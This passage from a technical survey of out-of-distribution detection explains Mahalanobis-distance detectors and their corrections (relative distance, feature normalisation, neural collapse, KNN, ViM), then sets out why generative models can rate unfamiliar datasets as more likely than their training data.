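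More data does not help if it is unrepresentative. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) points out that a few atypical training examples can inflate the variance in the directions where novel inputs would lie, and proposes adjusting the covariance matrix for each new input.

### Memory and computing cost

Once the class means and the inverse covariance are computed, the detector no longer needs the training data. It stores only the $K$ means, each of length $m$, and the $m \times m$ inverse covariance matrix. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes and a network with 1,024 features, that is about 2 million numbers, or 8 megabytes at four bytes each. A nearest-neighbour detector that kept the features of all 1.2 million training images would need about 5 gigabytes.

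Computing each class's distance directly takes one matrix-vector multiplication per class, or about a billion scalar multiplications in the ImageNet case. Factoring the inverse covariance as $\Sigma^{-1} = W^\top W$ avoids most of this work, because the Mahalanobis distance between $h$ and $\mu_k$ equals the squared Euclidean distance between $Wh$ and $W\mu_k$. The detector can store the vectors $W\mu_k$ in advance, compute $Wh$ once per input and compare it with each of them, which takes about 2 million multiplications.

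Adding a class also takes little computation. Lee and colleagues compute the new class's mean and covariance from its examples, then average that covariance into the shared matrix, giving every class equal weight. If many flagged inputs turn out to belong to one new class, a builder can add it without retraining the network.

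## When the Mahalanobis distance fails and how it is corrected

The Mahalanobis distance adds one term for every direction in feature space and divides each term by a variance that all classes are assumed to share. It can fail when the sum includes hundreds of directions in which the outliers look normal, or when the shared variance fits few of the classes.

### Near-OOD inputs and irrelevant directions

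Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) found in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* that the distance is highly effective on far-OOD data but often fails on near-OOD data. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, it detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 74.91%, compared with 80.14% for the same network's softmax confidence.

Like Kamoi and Kobayashi, they split the distance into contributions from the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$. Along the 120 directions with the largest variance, CIFAR-10 images were clearly farther from the class means than CIFAR-100 images. Along the other directions, the two sets were about equally far away, but these directions contributed much of the total distance, so their random variation hid the difference in the first 120.

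A simulation in the same paper illustrates the problem with 1,024 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. On the first feature, two familiar classes are centred at −1 and 1, and the outliers are centred at −3 and 3. All groups match on the other features. A typical outlier is eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, which adds 64 to its squared distance. But the other 1,023 features add about 1,023 to every input's squared distance, with a standard deviation of 45. The AUROC was only 83.13%, although the first feature alone separates the groups perfectly.

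The proposed correction, the relative Mahalanobis distance, fits one more Gaussian to all the training features without using their labels. If $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are its mean and covariance, the relative distance is

$$d_{\mathrm{rel}}(h) = \min_k\,(h-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_k) - (h-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(h-\mu_0)$$

and the novelty score is $-d_{\mathrm{rel}}(h)$. There is nothing to tune. In the simulation, the 1,023 uninformative features cancel and the AUROC rises to 100%.

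If the two classes in the earlier example are equally common, the global Gaussian has mean $(3,0)$ and covariance $\mathrm{diag}(13, 0.25)$. The variance along the first feature rises from 4 to 13 because it includes the gap between the classes.

| Point | Distance to nearest class | Distance to global Gaussian | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| $(3,0)$ | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
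| $(0,2)$ | 16 | 16.69 | −0.69 |
| $(20,0)$ | 49 | 22.23 | 26.77 |

The ordinary distance ranks $(0,2)$ as much less familiar than $(3,0)$, and the relative distance reverses this order. The point $(0,2)$ now scores the same as the class mean $(0,0)$, because the second feature adds 16 to both of the distances being subtracted and so cancels. This improves detection if the second feature records something irrelevant, such as background colour, but seriously harms it if the outliers are unusual only in that feature.

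The same cancellation happens in real networks. The global covariance equals the within-class covariance plus the covariance of the class means. If we rescale the features so that $\Sigma$ becomes the identity matrix, every direction perpendicular to the differences between class means contributes equally to both distances. At most $K-1$ directions can therefore affect the relative distance, or nine for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Kamoi and Kobayashi's results suggest that this might hurt detection, since the nine directions with the most variance were worse at detecting SVHN than the other 503.

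For near-OOD data, the high-variance directions matter more. When Ren and colleagues used only the top directions to separate CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, the AUROC peaked at 79.72% with 76 directions. Leaving out the top directions lowered the AUROC. The marginal distance, which the relative distance subtracts, did well on SVHN but on its own reached an AUROC of only 52.88% on this pair.

The relative distance also implicitly assumes that outliers follow the global Gaussian, meaning that they resemble the training data as a whole without belonging to any class. Up to a constant factor and an added constant, it is the logarithm of the ratio between the global Gaussian's density and that of the nearest class, which makes it close to the best possible score for such outliers. The assumption fits near-OOD data much better than images of house numbers. The idea came from likelihood ratios for generative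 models, which have a similar problem.

The table gives the AUROC on three near-OOD tasks. In the genomics task, the classifier sorts DNA fragments of 250 letters into ten classes of bacteria, and the outliers come from 60 other classes. The CLINC task again uses chatbot requests. BERT is a transformer that learns by filling in masked parts of a sequence, and the version used for the genomics task was trained on DNA.

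| Task | Network | Mahalanobis | Relative | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | Trained from scratch | 74.91% | 81.01% | 80.14% |
| | ViT, pretrained only | 67.19% | 79.91% | – |
| | ViT, fine-tuned | 94.42% | 93.09% | 92.30% |
| CLINC | BERT, pretrained only | 75.48% | 91.98% | – |
| | BERT, fine-tuned | 97.92% | 97.62% | 96.99% |
| Genomics | Trained from scratch | 53.10% | 68.98% | 66.53% |
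| | BERT, pretrained only | 48.46% | 60.36% | – |
| | BERT, fine-tuned | 55.87% | 72.04% | 72.02% |

The correction helps most when a pretrained network has not yet learned the familiar classes. Fine-tuning on those classes removes the advantage for images and chatbot requests, perhaps because it suppresses features that do not help separate the classes. For genomics, the advantage remains, but the relative distance is no better than softmax confidence after fine-tuning.

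The genomics results also show that more training can harm the ordinary distance. For the network trained from scratch, the ordinary distance's AUROC fell from 66.19% after 50,000 steps to 53.10% after 500,000, although the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82.20% to 85.71%. The relative distance improved along with accuracy. During BERT's fine-tuning, the ordinary distance briefly reached 77.49%, higher than the relative distance's final 72.04%, but a builder without outliers to test on could not have known when to stop training.

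The loss on far-OOD data can be large. For a ResNet-50 that Müller and Hein tested on ImageNet, the relative distance lowered FPR95 on near-OOD data from 75.5% to 64.6% but raised it on far-OOD data from 32.2% to 61.2%. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also found that subtracting a global term does not always help. Their score measures how much an input would increase the diversity of a class's features, and its global term can be switched off.

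*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* keeps the ordinary Mahalanobis distance but adjusts the covariance for each input. This raised the average AUROC over four near-OOD comparisons from 68.78% to 79.83%. The adjustment also improved the relative Mahalanobis distance, so subtracting the global term evidently does not correct every problem with the covariance.

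### Uneven feature lengths

The Mahalanobis distance also performs poorly with some strong classifiers. SwinV2-B, a version of the Swin transformer, classifies ImageNet with 87.1% accuracy, but Müller and Hein measured an FPR95 of 58.2% for its Mahalanobis distance on NINCO, a set of unfamiliar photographs whose makers removed images of ImageNet classes. A less accurate ViT, at 84.5%, had an FPR95 of 31.3%.

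They traced the difference to the length, or norm, of the feature vectors. If a class's features follow $N(\mu, \Sigma)$, the squared norm has

$$\text{mean} = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) + \|\mu\|^2, \qquad \text{variance} = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(2\lambda_i^2 + 4\mu_i^2\lambda_i\right)$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along eigenvector $i$ and $\mu_i$ is the mean's component along it. With many features of similar variance, the norm hardly changes from one input to the next. For example, the norm of 1,024 independent features with mean 0 and variance 1 is nearly always between 30 and 34.

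SwinV2-B also has 1,024 features. When Müller and Hein drew samples from the Gaussians fitted to its classes, the norms of the samples in each class stayed close to their average, as the formula predicts. The norms of the real training features varied far more, both within and between classes.

Quantile plots confirmed that the features were not Gaussian. To make such a plot, one subtracts the class means from the features, sorts the results along one direction, and compares them with the values expected from a Gaussian distribution. Gaussian features give a straight line. For SwinV2-B and another transformer, DeiT3, the ends of the line bent away sharply because extreme values were much more common than in a Gaussian distribution.

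The assumption of a shared covariance failed as well. To measure by how much, they compared the covariance $\Sigma_k$ of each class with the shared one:

$$A_k = \Sigma^{-1/2}(\Sigma_k - \Sigma)\Sigma^{-1/2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_u\left[(u^\top A_k u)^2\right] = \frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(A_k^2) + \mathrm{tr}(A_k)^2}{m(m+2)}$$

Here $u$ is a random unit vector, and $u^\top A_k u$ is the relative difference between the class's variance and the shared variance along $u$. A class whose variance is 50% above the shared variance in every direction scores 0.25. The average over all classes was 0.26 for SwinV2-B, 0.24 for DeiT3 and only 0.05 for the ViT that worked well.

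The distance then depends on the feature norm. On SwinV2-B, inputs with larger feature norms had larger Mahalanobis distances whether they were familiar or not, and unfamiliar images with small feature norms passed as familiar. Müller and Hein tested this dependence by multiplying the features of the NINCO images by a constant and leaving the ImageNet features unchanged. Doubling the NINCO features reduced FPR95 to zero, and halving them raised it to 100%. The detector still accepted every NINCO image when its features were shrunk to the zero vector, which carries no information about the image.

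The Mahalanobis formula can count the zero vector as familiar. The average distance of the training inputs from their own class means always equals the number of features, here 1,024. The zero vector's distance from class $k$ is $\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k$. If this is well below 1,024 for even one class, the zero vector may lie closer to that class's mean than most of the class's members do.

Small feature norms also explain why the Mahalanobis distance fails on some images that should be very easy to reject. Bitterwolf and colleagues had earlier introduced 17 tests with synthetic images, including black images and images of a single colour. A detector fails a test if its FPR95 is 10% or more. With SwinV2-B, the Mahalanobis distance failed ten of the 17. Images with so little variation often produce weak activations throughout the network and therefore short feature vectors.

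### Normalising the features

The remedy that Müller and Hein propose, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its norm:

$$\hat h = \frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

The builder does this before computing the class means and the covariance, and again for each new input. The rest of the procedure stays the same. With SwinV2-B, this change reduced FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%, and the detector no longer failed any of the 17 synthetic tests. The class-variance deviation fell from 0.26 to 0.12, and the quantile plots became straighter.

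After normalisation, the familiar images that the detector wrongly flagged came from 728 of the 1,000 classes, up from 634. This is another sign of a better fit, because these false alarms would be spread evenly over all the classes if the shared covariance suited every one. Some classes still get more than their share.

Normalisation improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance for 41 of 44 ImageNet models, but it did not always fix failures on the synthetic tests. One ConvNeXt model trained without extra data failed 16 tests before normalisation and 15 after, and a similar DeiT3 model failed 14 before and 15 after. Builders therefore still have reason to run these tests, which do not require collecting real outliers.

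The ViT that worked well without normalisation was trained with "augreg", a carefully tuned combination of data augmentation and regularisation. Its feature norms vary little and do not correlate with the Mahalanobis distance, and its class-variance deviation is 0.05 both with and without normalisation. Normalisation therefore had nothing to correct, and it raised FPR95 on NINCO from 31.3% to 35.7%. It also discards the length of the feature vectors, so two inputs whose features point in the same direction get the same score, which may explain the worse result.

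The good behaviour seems to come from the final stage of training rather than the architecture. Another model, "augreg2", starts from the same pretrained network but uses a different learning rate and different augmentations in fine-tuning. It classifies slightly better, but its norms vary widely and its FPR95 on NINCO is 69.8%, which normalisation cuts to 45.9%. Müller and Hein leave open why the original recipe produces such regular features. Anyone can check for the problem before choosing a score by measuring the spread of the norms and the class-variance deviation, which requires only familiar data.

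Normalisation also improves the relative distance. On SwinV2-B, it reduced the relative distance's FPR95 on NINCO from 48.2% to 34.4%, but combining the two corrections was still slightly worse than using normalisation alone.

Some methods treat a small norm alone as a sign of novelty. This is risky for ordinary pretrained networks, where Müller and Hein found that natural outliers such as NINCO images often have larger norms than ImageNet images. Artificial noise tends to have smaller norms.

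### Features compressed by training

Late in training, classifiers tend towards a state called neural collapse. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) describes how the features of each class gather at the class mean, so the within-class covariance shrinks towards zero. The class means also move until they are all equally far apart. The angle between any two of the $K$ means, measured from their common centre, then has a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$, or $-1/9$ for ten classes.

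This should help a detector if only familiar inputs gather at the class means, because outliers would then stand out more. If the network also maps outliers close to the means, as in the earlier example of dogs among the cats, the features retain little information that could distinguish them from familiar inputs.

Supervised contrastive training directly encourages compact classes by pulling together the features of images from the same class and pushing apart those from different classes. For a ResNet-50 trained this way on ImageNet, Müller and Hein found that the Mahalanobis distance had an average FPR95 of 95.5% over five unfamiliar datasets, which is no better than guessing. The relative distance lowered this only to 90.2%. Normalising the features reduced the ordinary distance's FPR95 to 44.5% and the number of failed synthetic tests from 17 to none. On CIFAR-10, normalisation raised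 the AUROC of a similar network from 59.00% to 96.80%.

This failure is better understood as an extreme case of uneven norms. Contrastive training usually compares only the directions of feature vectors, so the loss does not keep their lengths similar. Compactness can't have been the main problem, because normalisation fixes the failure without making the features less compact.

Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested compactness with features that were already normalised. Ray trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without centre loss, a training penalty that grows with the distance between each input's features and the centre of its class. The detector computed the Mahalanobis distance from two layers, then used a small network to combine it with cosine similarity to the class means and the spread of the softmax probabilities. The AUROC, averaged over SVHN, 50 classes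 of CIFAR-100 and random noise, was 94.83% without centre loss and 93.66% with it, although centre loss slightly improved classification.

The difference is too small to settle the question. It comes from one training run of each version, and repeating the version with centre loss five times gave a standard deviation of 0.85 points. The small network was also trained on SVHN images, though not the ones in the test. This probably did not inflate the results much, because a version trained only on noise did slightly better on SVHN (92.22% against 91.63%).

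Kim and Yoon instead use collapse as a source of information. A familiar input in a collapsed feature space is close to one class mean and about equally far from all the others. Its distances to the classes therefore have a high variance, while an outlier's distances tend to be more alike. For example, if one input has distances of 70, 140, 140 and 140 to four classes and another has 70, 80, 80 and 80, the smallest distance is the same for both, but the variances are 919 and 19.

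Their score adds this variance to Mahalanobis++ and outperformed the existing Mahalanobis scores on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In the theory's ideal case, the class means are equally spaced. ViT-B cannot reach this arrangement on ImageNet, because a thousand equally spaced means require at least 999 features and it has only 768. Pasarkar and Dieng also warn that scores designed around neural collapse can do worse on classifiers that have not collapsed.

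### Using earlier layers

Earlier layers, which GRAM also uses, may retain information that the final features have lost. Ray's detector combines the final features with those from the second of the network's four stages, which respond more to texture. The final features alone gave an average AUROC of 92.70%. Ray compares this with 94.83% for the best version, but that version also drops centre loss, which the single-layer version apparently keeps. The fairer comparison is with the two-layer version that keeps centre loss, which scored 93.66%, about one point higher than the final features alone.

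In *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2025) applied the energy formula to the activations of every layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, instead of to the logits. The table compares the usual energy score with the best hidden layer, which they chose using the outliers themselves, and with two ways of combining layers.

| Score | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
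|---|---|---|
| Energy of the logits | 87.58% | 91.21% |
| Best hidden layer, chosen with outliers | 90.25% | 96.00% |
| Nearest neighbours on all layers' energies | 85.09% | 88.98% |
| Mahalanobis distances from several layers | 60.43% | 73.90% |

The network's layers clearly contain useful information, but someone building a detector without example outliers has no good way to find it. Different outliers stood out in different layers, and some layers gave outliers lower energy than familiar images. The multi-layer Mahalanobis score reached 99.17% on MNIST digits but only 52.47% on Textures, so its average over datasets is a poor guide to how it would do on a new one.

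*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes that methods for combining layers often rely on real or synthetic outliers for calibration, as the original 2018 method did. *MM++* (2026) extends Mahalanobis++ to several layers. It keeps the last layer, selects the most informative of the others and joins their features into a single vector, so it chooses layers instead of weighting each layer's distance separately.

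### Nearest neighbours and ViM

Two other feature-based scores avoid the Gaussian model. The $k$-nearest-neighbour score (KNN) normalises the features and measures the distance to the training examples themselves:

$$s(x) = -r_k(\hat h)$$

where $r_k(\hat h)$ is the $k$-th smallest Euclidean distance between $\hat h$ and the normalised training features. KNN doesn't need labels, and a class can have any shape or consist of several separate clusters. It does assume that Euclidean distance is meaningful, so it gives no extra weight to the low-variance directions in which the Mahalanobis distance is most sensitive.

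The choice of $k$ affects which distances the KNN score measures. Müller and Hein follow the usual recommendation of $k = 1000$ for ImageNet, which is not far below the number of training images in each class. Even if an input's 1000 nearest neighbours all belong to its own class, the score reflects the distance to one of the more remote members of that class. With only 500 images per class, as in CIFAR-100, the 1000 nearest neighbours would always include images from other classes. KNN also has to search the stored training features for each new input, which Pasarkar and Dieng consider a significant burden.

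KNN can work where the Gaussian model fails. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, Ray measured an average AUROC of 89.67% for KNN and 67.90% for the Mahalanobis distance without normalisation. However, that classifier was only 87.06% accurate, which is weak for CIFAR-10.

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features with logits. It assumes that familiar features lie close to a subspace with fewer dimensions than the whole feature space, and it treats whatever falls outside as evidence of novelty. The procedure has four steps:

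1. Move the origin of feature space to a point $o$ where all the logits are zero, or as close to zero as possible.
2. Find the $D$ main directions of the shifted training features, using eigenvectors, and call the subspace they span $P$.
3. For a new input, compute the residual $r(x)$, which is the part of $h - o$ at right angles to $P$.
4. Turn the residual's length into an extra "virtual" logit $z_0 = \alpha\|r(x)\|$, and apply the softmax to all $K+1$ logits.

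The constant $\alpha$ is the sum of the largest logits of the training inputs divided by the sum of their residual lengths, so that the virtual logit has a similar scale to the real ones. The score is minus the probability of the virtual class:

$$s(x) = -\frac{e^{z_0}}{e^{z_0} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

Since $\sum_k e^{z_k} = e^{-E(x)}$, this ranks inputs in the same order as $-E(x) - \alpha\|r(x)\|$. ViM is therefore the energy score with a penalty proportional to the distance from the subspace. For example, if $\alpha = 4$ and two inputs both have $-E(x) = 12$, but their residuals have lengths 3 and 4.5, they get the same energy score but penalised values of 0 and −6.

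ViM doesn't need class means or a covariance matrix for each class. Like the Mahalanobis distance, it uses directions in which familiar inputs vary little, but it doesn't divide by the variances along them, so a nearly zero eigenvalue cannot magnify noise. Its subspace dimension $D$ has to be chosen in advance, and Müller and Hein use $D = 512$ for SwinV2-B, half of its 1,024 features.

The final table gives their FPR95 results for SwinV2-B. NINCO and SSB-hard are near-OOD, and the other three datasets are far-OOD.

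| Score | NINCO | SSB-hard | Textures | OpenImages-O | iNaturalist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48.2% | 63.8% | 51.7% | 32.5% | 21.1% | 43.4% |
| Energy | 38.3% | 47.8% | 50.9% | 26.3% | 13.9% | 35.5% |
| KNN | 57.2% | 82.3% | 35.4% | 18.5% | 6.8% | 40.0% |
| ViM | 50.4% | 75.7% | 35.4% | 15.4% | 1.7% | 35.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 58.2% | 81.4% | 41.5% | 23.2% | 3.5% | 41.6% |
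| Relative Mahalanobis | 48.2% | 74.0% | 39.7% | 19.3% | 3.5% | 36.9% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 31.3% | 62.0% | 28.7% | 9.7% | 1.6% | 26.7% |

KNN and Mahalanobis++ use the same normalised features, so the gap between them comes from how they measure distance. On this model, fitting a Gaussian to those features works much better than using no distributional model, even though the fit is still imperfect. SSB-hard is the exception to the success of Mahalanobis++, which misses 62.0% of the images there, while energy misses 47.8%. A builder who expects outliers of that kind would do better with this network's logits than with any of the feature distances.

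## Why a generative model can rate unfamiliar data as more likely

Bishop's 1994 rule flags any input that a model of the training data assigns a low density. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this rule on modern models and found that a model can rate a whole unfamiliar dataset as more likely than the data it was trained on. Researchers have since proposed several explanations, but disagree about whether a better model would solve the problem.

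### Flows and bits per dimension

Many of the experiments use normalizing flows because these models compute densities exactly. A flow is an invertible function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a latent vector $z$ of the same length. Training adjusts $f$ so that the latent vectors of the training images resemble samples from a simple distribution $p_z$, usually a standard Gaussian. Running $f$ backwards on a Gaussian sample generates a new image. The density of an image follows from the change-of-variables formula:

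$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The last term, the volume term, measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. Suppose $x$ is a single number and $f(x) = 2x$. Then $f$ maps an interval of width 0.1 around $x$ to an interval of width 0.2 around $z$. Both intervals contain the same probability, so the density at $x$ is twice the density at $z$.

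Glow and RealNVP, two widely used flows, build $f$ from many coupling layers. Each layer divides the values it receives into two groups. It leaves $x_{\mathrm{id}}$ unchanged and uses it to compute a shift $t$ and a scale $s$ for the other group:

$$y_{\mathrm{change}} = \left(x_{\mathrm{change}} + t(x_{\mathrm{id}})\right)\odot e^{s(x_{\mathrm{id}})}$$

The layer is easy to invert because $x_{\mathrm{id}}$ is still available, and its volume term is just the sum of the values in $s$.

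Researchers usually report likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. A model that assigned equal probability to all 256 brightness levels would score 8 bits per dimension on every image.

### The 2018 experiment

Nalisnick and colleagues trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 and another on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They then measured the likelihood of other images under each model.

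| Images | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Test images from the same dataset | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Unfamiliar dataset | 2.389 (SVHN) | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| Constant image | 0.589 (grey) | 0.339 (black) |
| Random image | 15.773 | 8.686 |

The average log-likelihood of SVHN images is 1.075 bits per dimension higher than that of CIFAR-10 test images, or about 3,300 bits per image. A typical SVHN image therefore has a density about $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. Histograms showed that the whole SVHN distribution was shifted towards higher likelihoods, so a few odd images could not explain the difference.

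The model gives random images a far lower likelihood than familiar ones, so it does not rate all unfamiliar data as more likely. The failure also occurs in only one direction. A Glow model trained on SVHN correctly gives CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than house numbers, and one trained on MNIST correctly gives images of clothing a lower likelihood than digits. A model trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, gives SVHN a higher likelihood than its own training data. One trained on ImageNet gives SVHN a much higher likelihood than ImageNet images, and both CIFAR datasets a modestly higher one.

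Other kinds of generative model behave similarly. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversals with PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the preceding ones, and with variational autoencoders (VAEs), which encode an image as a latent vector and then decode it. In *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022), the likelihood of a VAE trained on FashionMNIST had an AUROC of 99.8% against SVHN but only 16.5% against MNIST. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar, the AUROC was 6.3% for a flow and 6.4% for a diffusion model. With the datasets swapped, the figures were 98.7% and 99.6%.

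The 2018 experiments also ruled out some simple causes. Averaging the likelihoods of five independently trained Glow models left the gap almost unchanged. Stopping training earlier would not have helped either, because SVHN needed fewer bits than CIFAR-10 throughout training. SVHN still had the higher likelihood when Nalisnick and colleagues built a constant-volume Glow, whose coupling layers only shift values and never scale them, so that the volume term is the same for every image. They had suspected the volume term because SVHN had much higher volume terms than CIFAR-10 but slightly lower values of $\log p_z$ in the original model.

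### Lower variance around a shared mean

The constant-volume model is simple enough to analyse. Let $p^*$ be the distribution of the training images, $q$ that of the outliers and $p$ the model. Nalisnick and colleagues approximated $\log p$ near a point $x_0$ by a quadratic. If both datasets have their mean at $x_0$, the linear terms cancel and the difference in average log-likelihood is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Tr}\left\{\nabla^2\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\right\}$$

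where $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ are the covariances of the two datasets. If the log-density curves downwards around $x_0$, images lose likelihood as they move away from it. The dataset that stays closer to the mean then has the higher average.

SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar average pixel values, but SVHN varies less. For a constant-volume Glow with a Gaussian latent distribution of variance $\sigma^2$, the measured variances give

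$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right)$$

The three numbers are how much CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in each colour channel, summed over all pixel positions. Each $\alpha_c$ depends on the network's weights, but its square cannot be negative. The formula therefore predicts that SVHN gets the higher likelihood whatever the weights are, which would explain why an ensemble doesn't help.

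This explanation correctly predicts several other results. ImageNet has the highest variance of the datasets, and a model trained on it assigns higher likelihood to both CIFAR datasets and SVHN than to ImageNet, with the largest gap for SVHN. Exchanging the training and test data reverses the sign of the formula, which explains why the failure occurs in only one direction. Nalisnick and colleagues also reduced the variance directly by moving every pixel value towards mid-grey, which raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images.

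But the approximation holds only near $x_0$, and they call it crude. It ignores correlations between pixels and the way each layer's shift depends on the other pixels, which gives a flow most of its flexibility. A rough calculation with the ordinary Glow shows how much these omissions matter. SVHN's total variance is 33.3 below CIFAR-10's 189.2, and its images need 1.075 fewer bits per dimension. Uniform random noise has a total variance of 256. If bits kept rising with variance at that rate, noise would need about 5.6 bits per dimension, but the random images needed 15.8. Their pixels vary more than those of photographs, but they also lack the usual similarity between neighbouring pixels.

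### High density with little probability

A model trained on CIFAR-10 does not generate house numbers, even though it gives them a higher density than its training images. Density is probability per unit of volume, so the chance of generating an image from some region depends on the region's volume as well as its density. The constant grey image has the highest likelihood in the CIFAR-10 model's column of the table above. It takes 0.589 bits for each of its 3,072 values, or about 1,809 bits in total, so the model would still generate it with a probability of only roughly $2^{-1809}$.

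A standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions shows the same effect without any neural network. Its log-density is

$$\log p(z) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\|z\|^2 - \tfrac{3072}{2}\log 2\pi$$

Samples from a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions have a squared norm that averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 78. Suppose the outliers come from $N(0, 0.5I)$, so their squared norm averages 1,536. Their log-likelihood under the standard Gaussian is then on average 768 nats higher than that of its own samples (one nat is about 1.44 bits). But their squared norms are about 20 standard deviations below 3,072, so the standard Gaussian would almost never produce such a sample. Its density is highest at the origin, but almost all of its probability lies in a thin shell at a radius of about 55, because there is so much more volume at that distance.

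Information theory describes this with the typical set. For $N$ independent draws from $p$, it contains the sequences that satisfy

$$\left|H(p) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(x_n)\right| \le \epsilon$$

where $H(p) = -\mathbb{E}_p[\log p(x)]$ is the entropy and $\epsilon$ a small tolerance. Nearly all long sequences belong to this set, but the most probable one may not. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. It is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. But there are so many sequences with exactly 75 heads that one of them occurs about 9% of the time, while all heads occurs about three times in ten trillion.

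For a single image, the corresponding test compares its log-likelihood with the training average and flags values that are too high or too low. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed such a test for generative models in their 2019 follow-up. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) also starts from the observation that a model's typical set and its high-density region may not coincide. If this explanation is right, house numbers and constant images should stand out by their unusually high likelihoods, even under a perfect model of CIFAR-10.

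### Entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, break the average log-likelihood into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] = -H(q) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, is the average of $\log(q(x)/p(x))$ over the outliers. It is zero if the model matches their distribution and positive otherwise. The entropy $H(q)$ is high for varied data and low for repetitive data. The same formula applies to the training distribution, so outliers have the higher average likelihood when

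$$H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) < H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)$$

A model can fit the outliers much worse than the familiar data and still rate them as more likely, if their entropy is low enough. In the Gaussian example, the outliers' entropy is 1,065 nats lower than the familiar data's, and their divergence from the model is 297 nats. Subtracting the divergence from the entropy gap gives the same 768 nats as before, even though the model fits its own distribution perfectly.

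Outliers can have a higher average log-likelihood without most of them scoring higher, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random familiar input. If the outliers' average is higher by $\mu$ and the variances of the two log-likelihoods add up to $\sigma^2$, this probability is at least $1-\sigma^2/\mu^2$. In the Gaussian example, $\mu$ is 768 and $\sigma^2$ is 1,920, so the probability is above 99.6% and the AUROC is below 0.4%.

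The figures from the 2018 experiment allow a rough estimate of the divergence for images. A Glow model trained on SVHN needed 2.057 bits per dimension for SVHN test images. Since the divergence cannot be negative, the entropy of SVHN is at most about that much. The CIFAR-10 model needed 2.389 bits per dimension for the same images, so the divergence accounts for at least 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image. SVHN still gets a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 because CIFAR-10 images need even more bits. The divergence also explains why the model does not generate house numbers. A distribution with an entropy of $H$ bits has roughly $2^H$ typical images. If the model gives each a probability of about $2^{-H-\mathrm{KL}}$, their total probability is about $2^{-\mathrm{KL}}$, or at most $2^{-1020}$ here.

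Based on entropy, we would expect the simpler of two datasets to have the higher likelihood, and constant images to have the highest of all. Several corrections are based on dividing by the likelihood of a second model, which cancels the entropy term on average. However, the formula is an identity that holds for every model, so it does not explain why the divergence of SVHN from the CIFAR-10 model isn't larger. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also did not measure how much each term contributes, because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

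### Low intrinsic dimension

Natural images fill only a small part of pixel space. Most changes to individual pixels turn a photograph into something that no camera would produce. An image's local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move from it and stay within the data. For example, a point on a circle drawn on a flat sheet has a local intrinsic dimension of 1, although the sheet has two dimensions.

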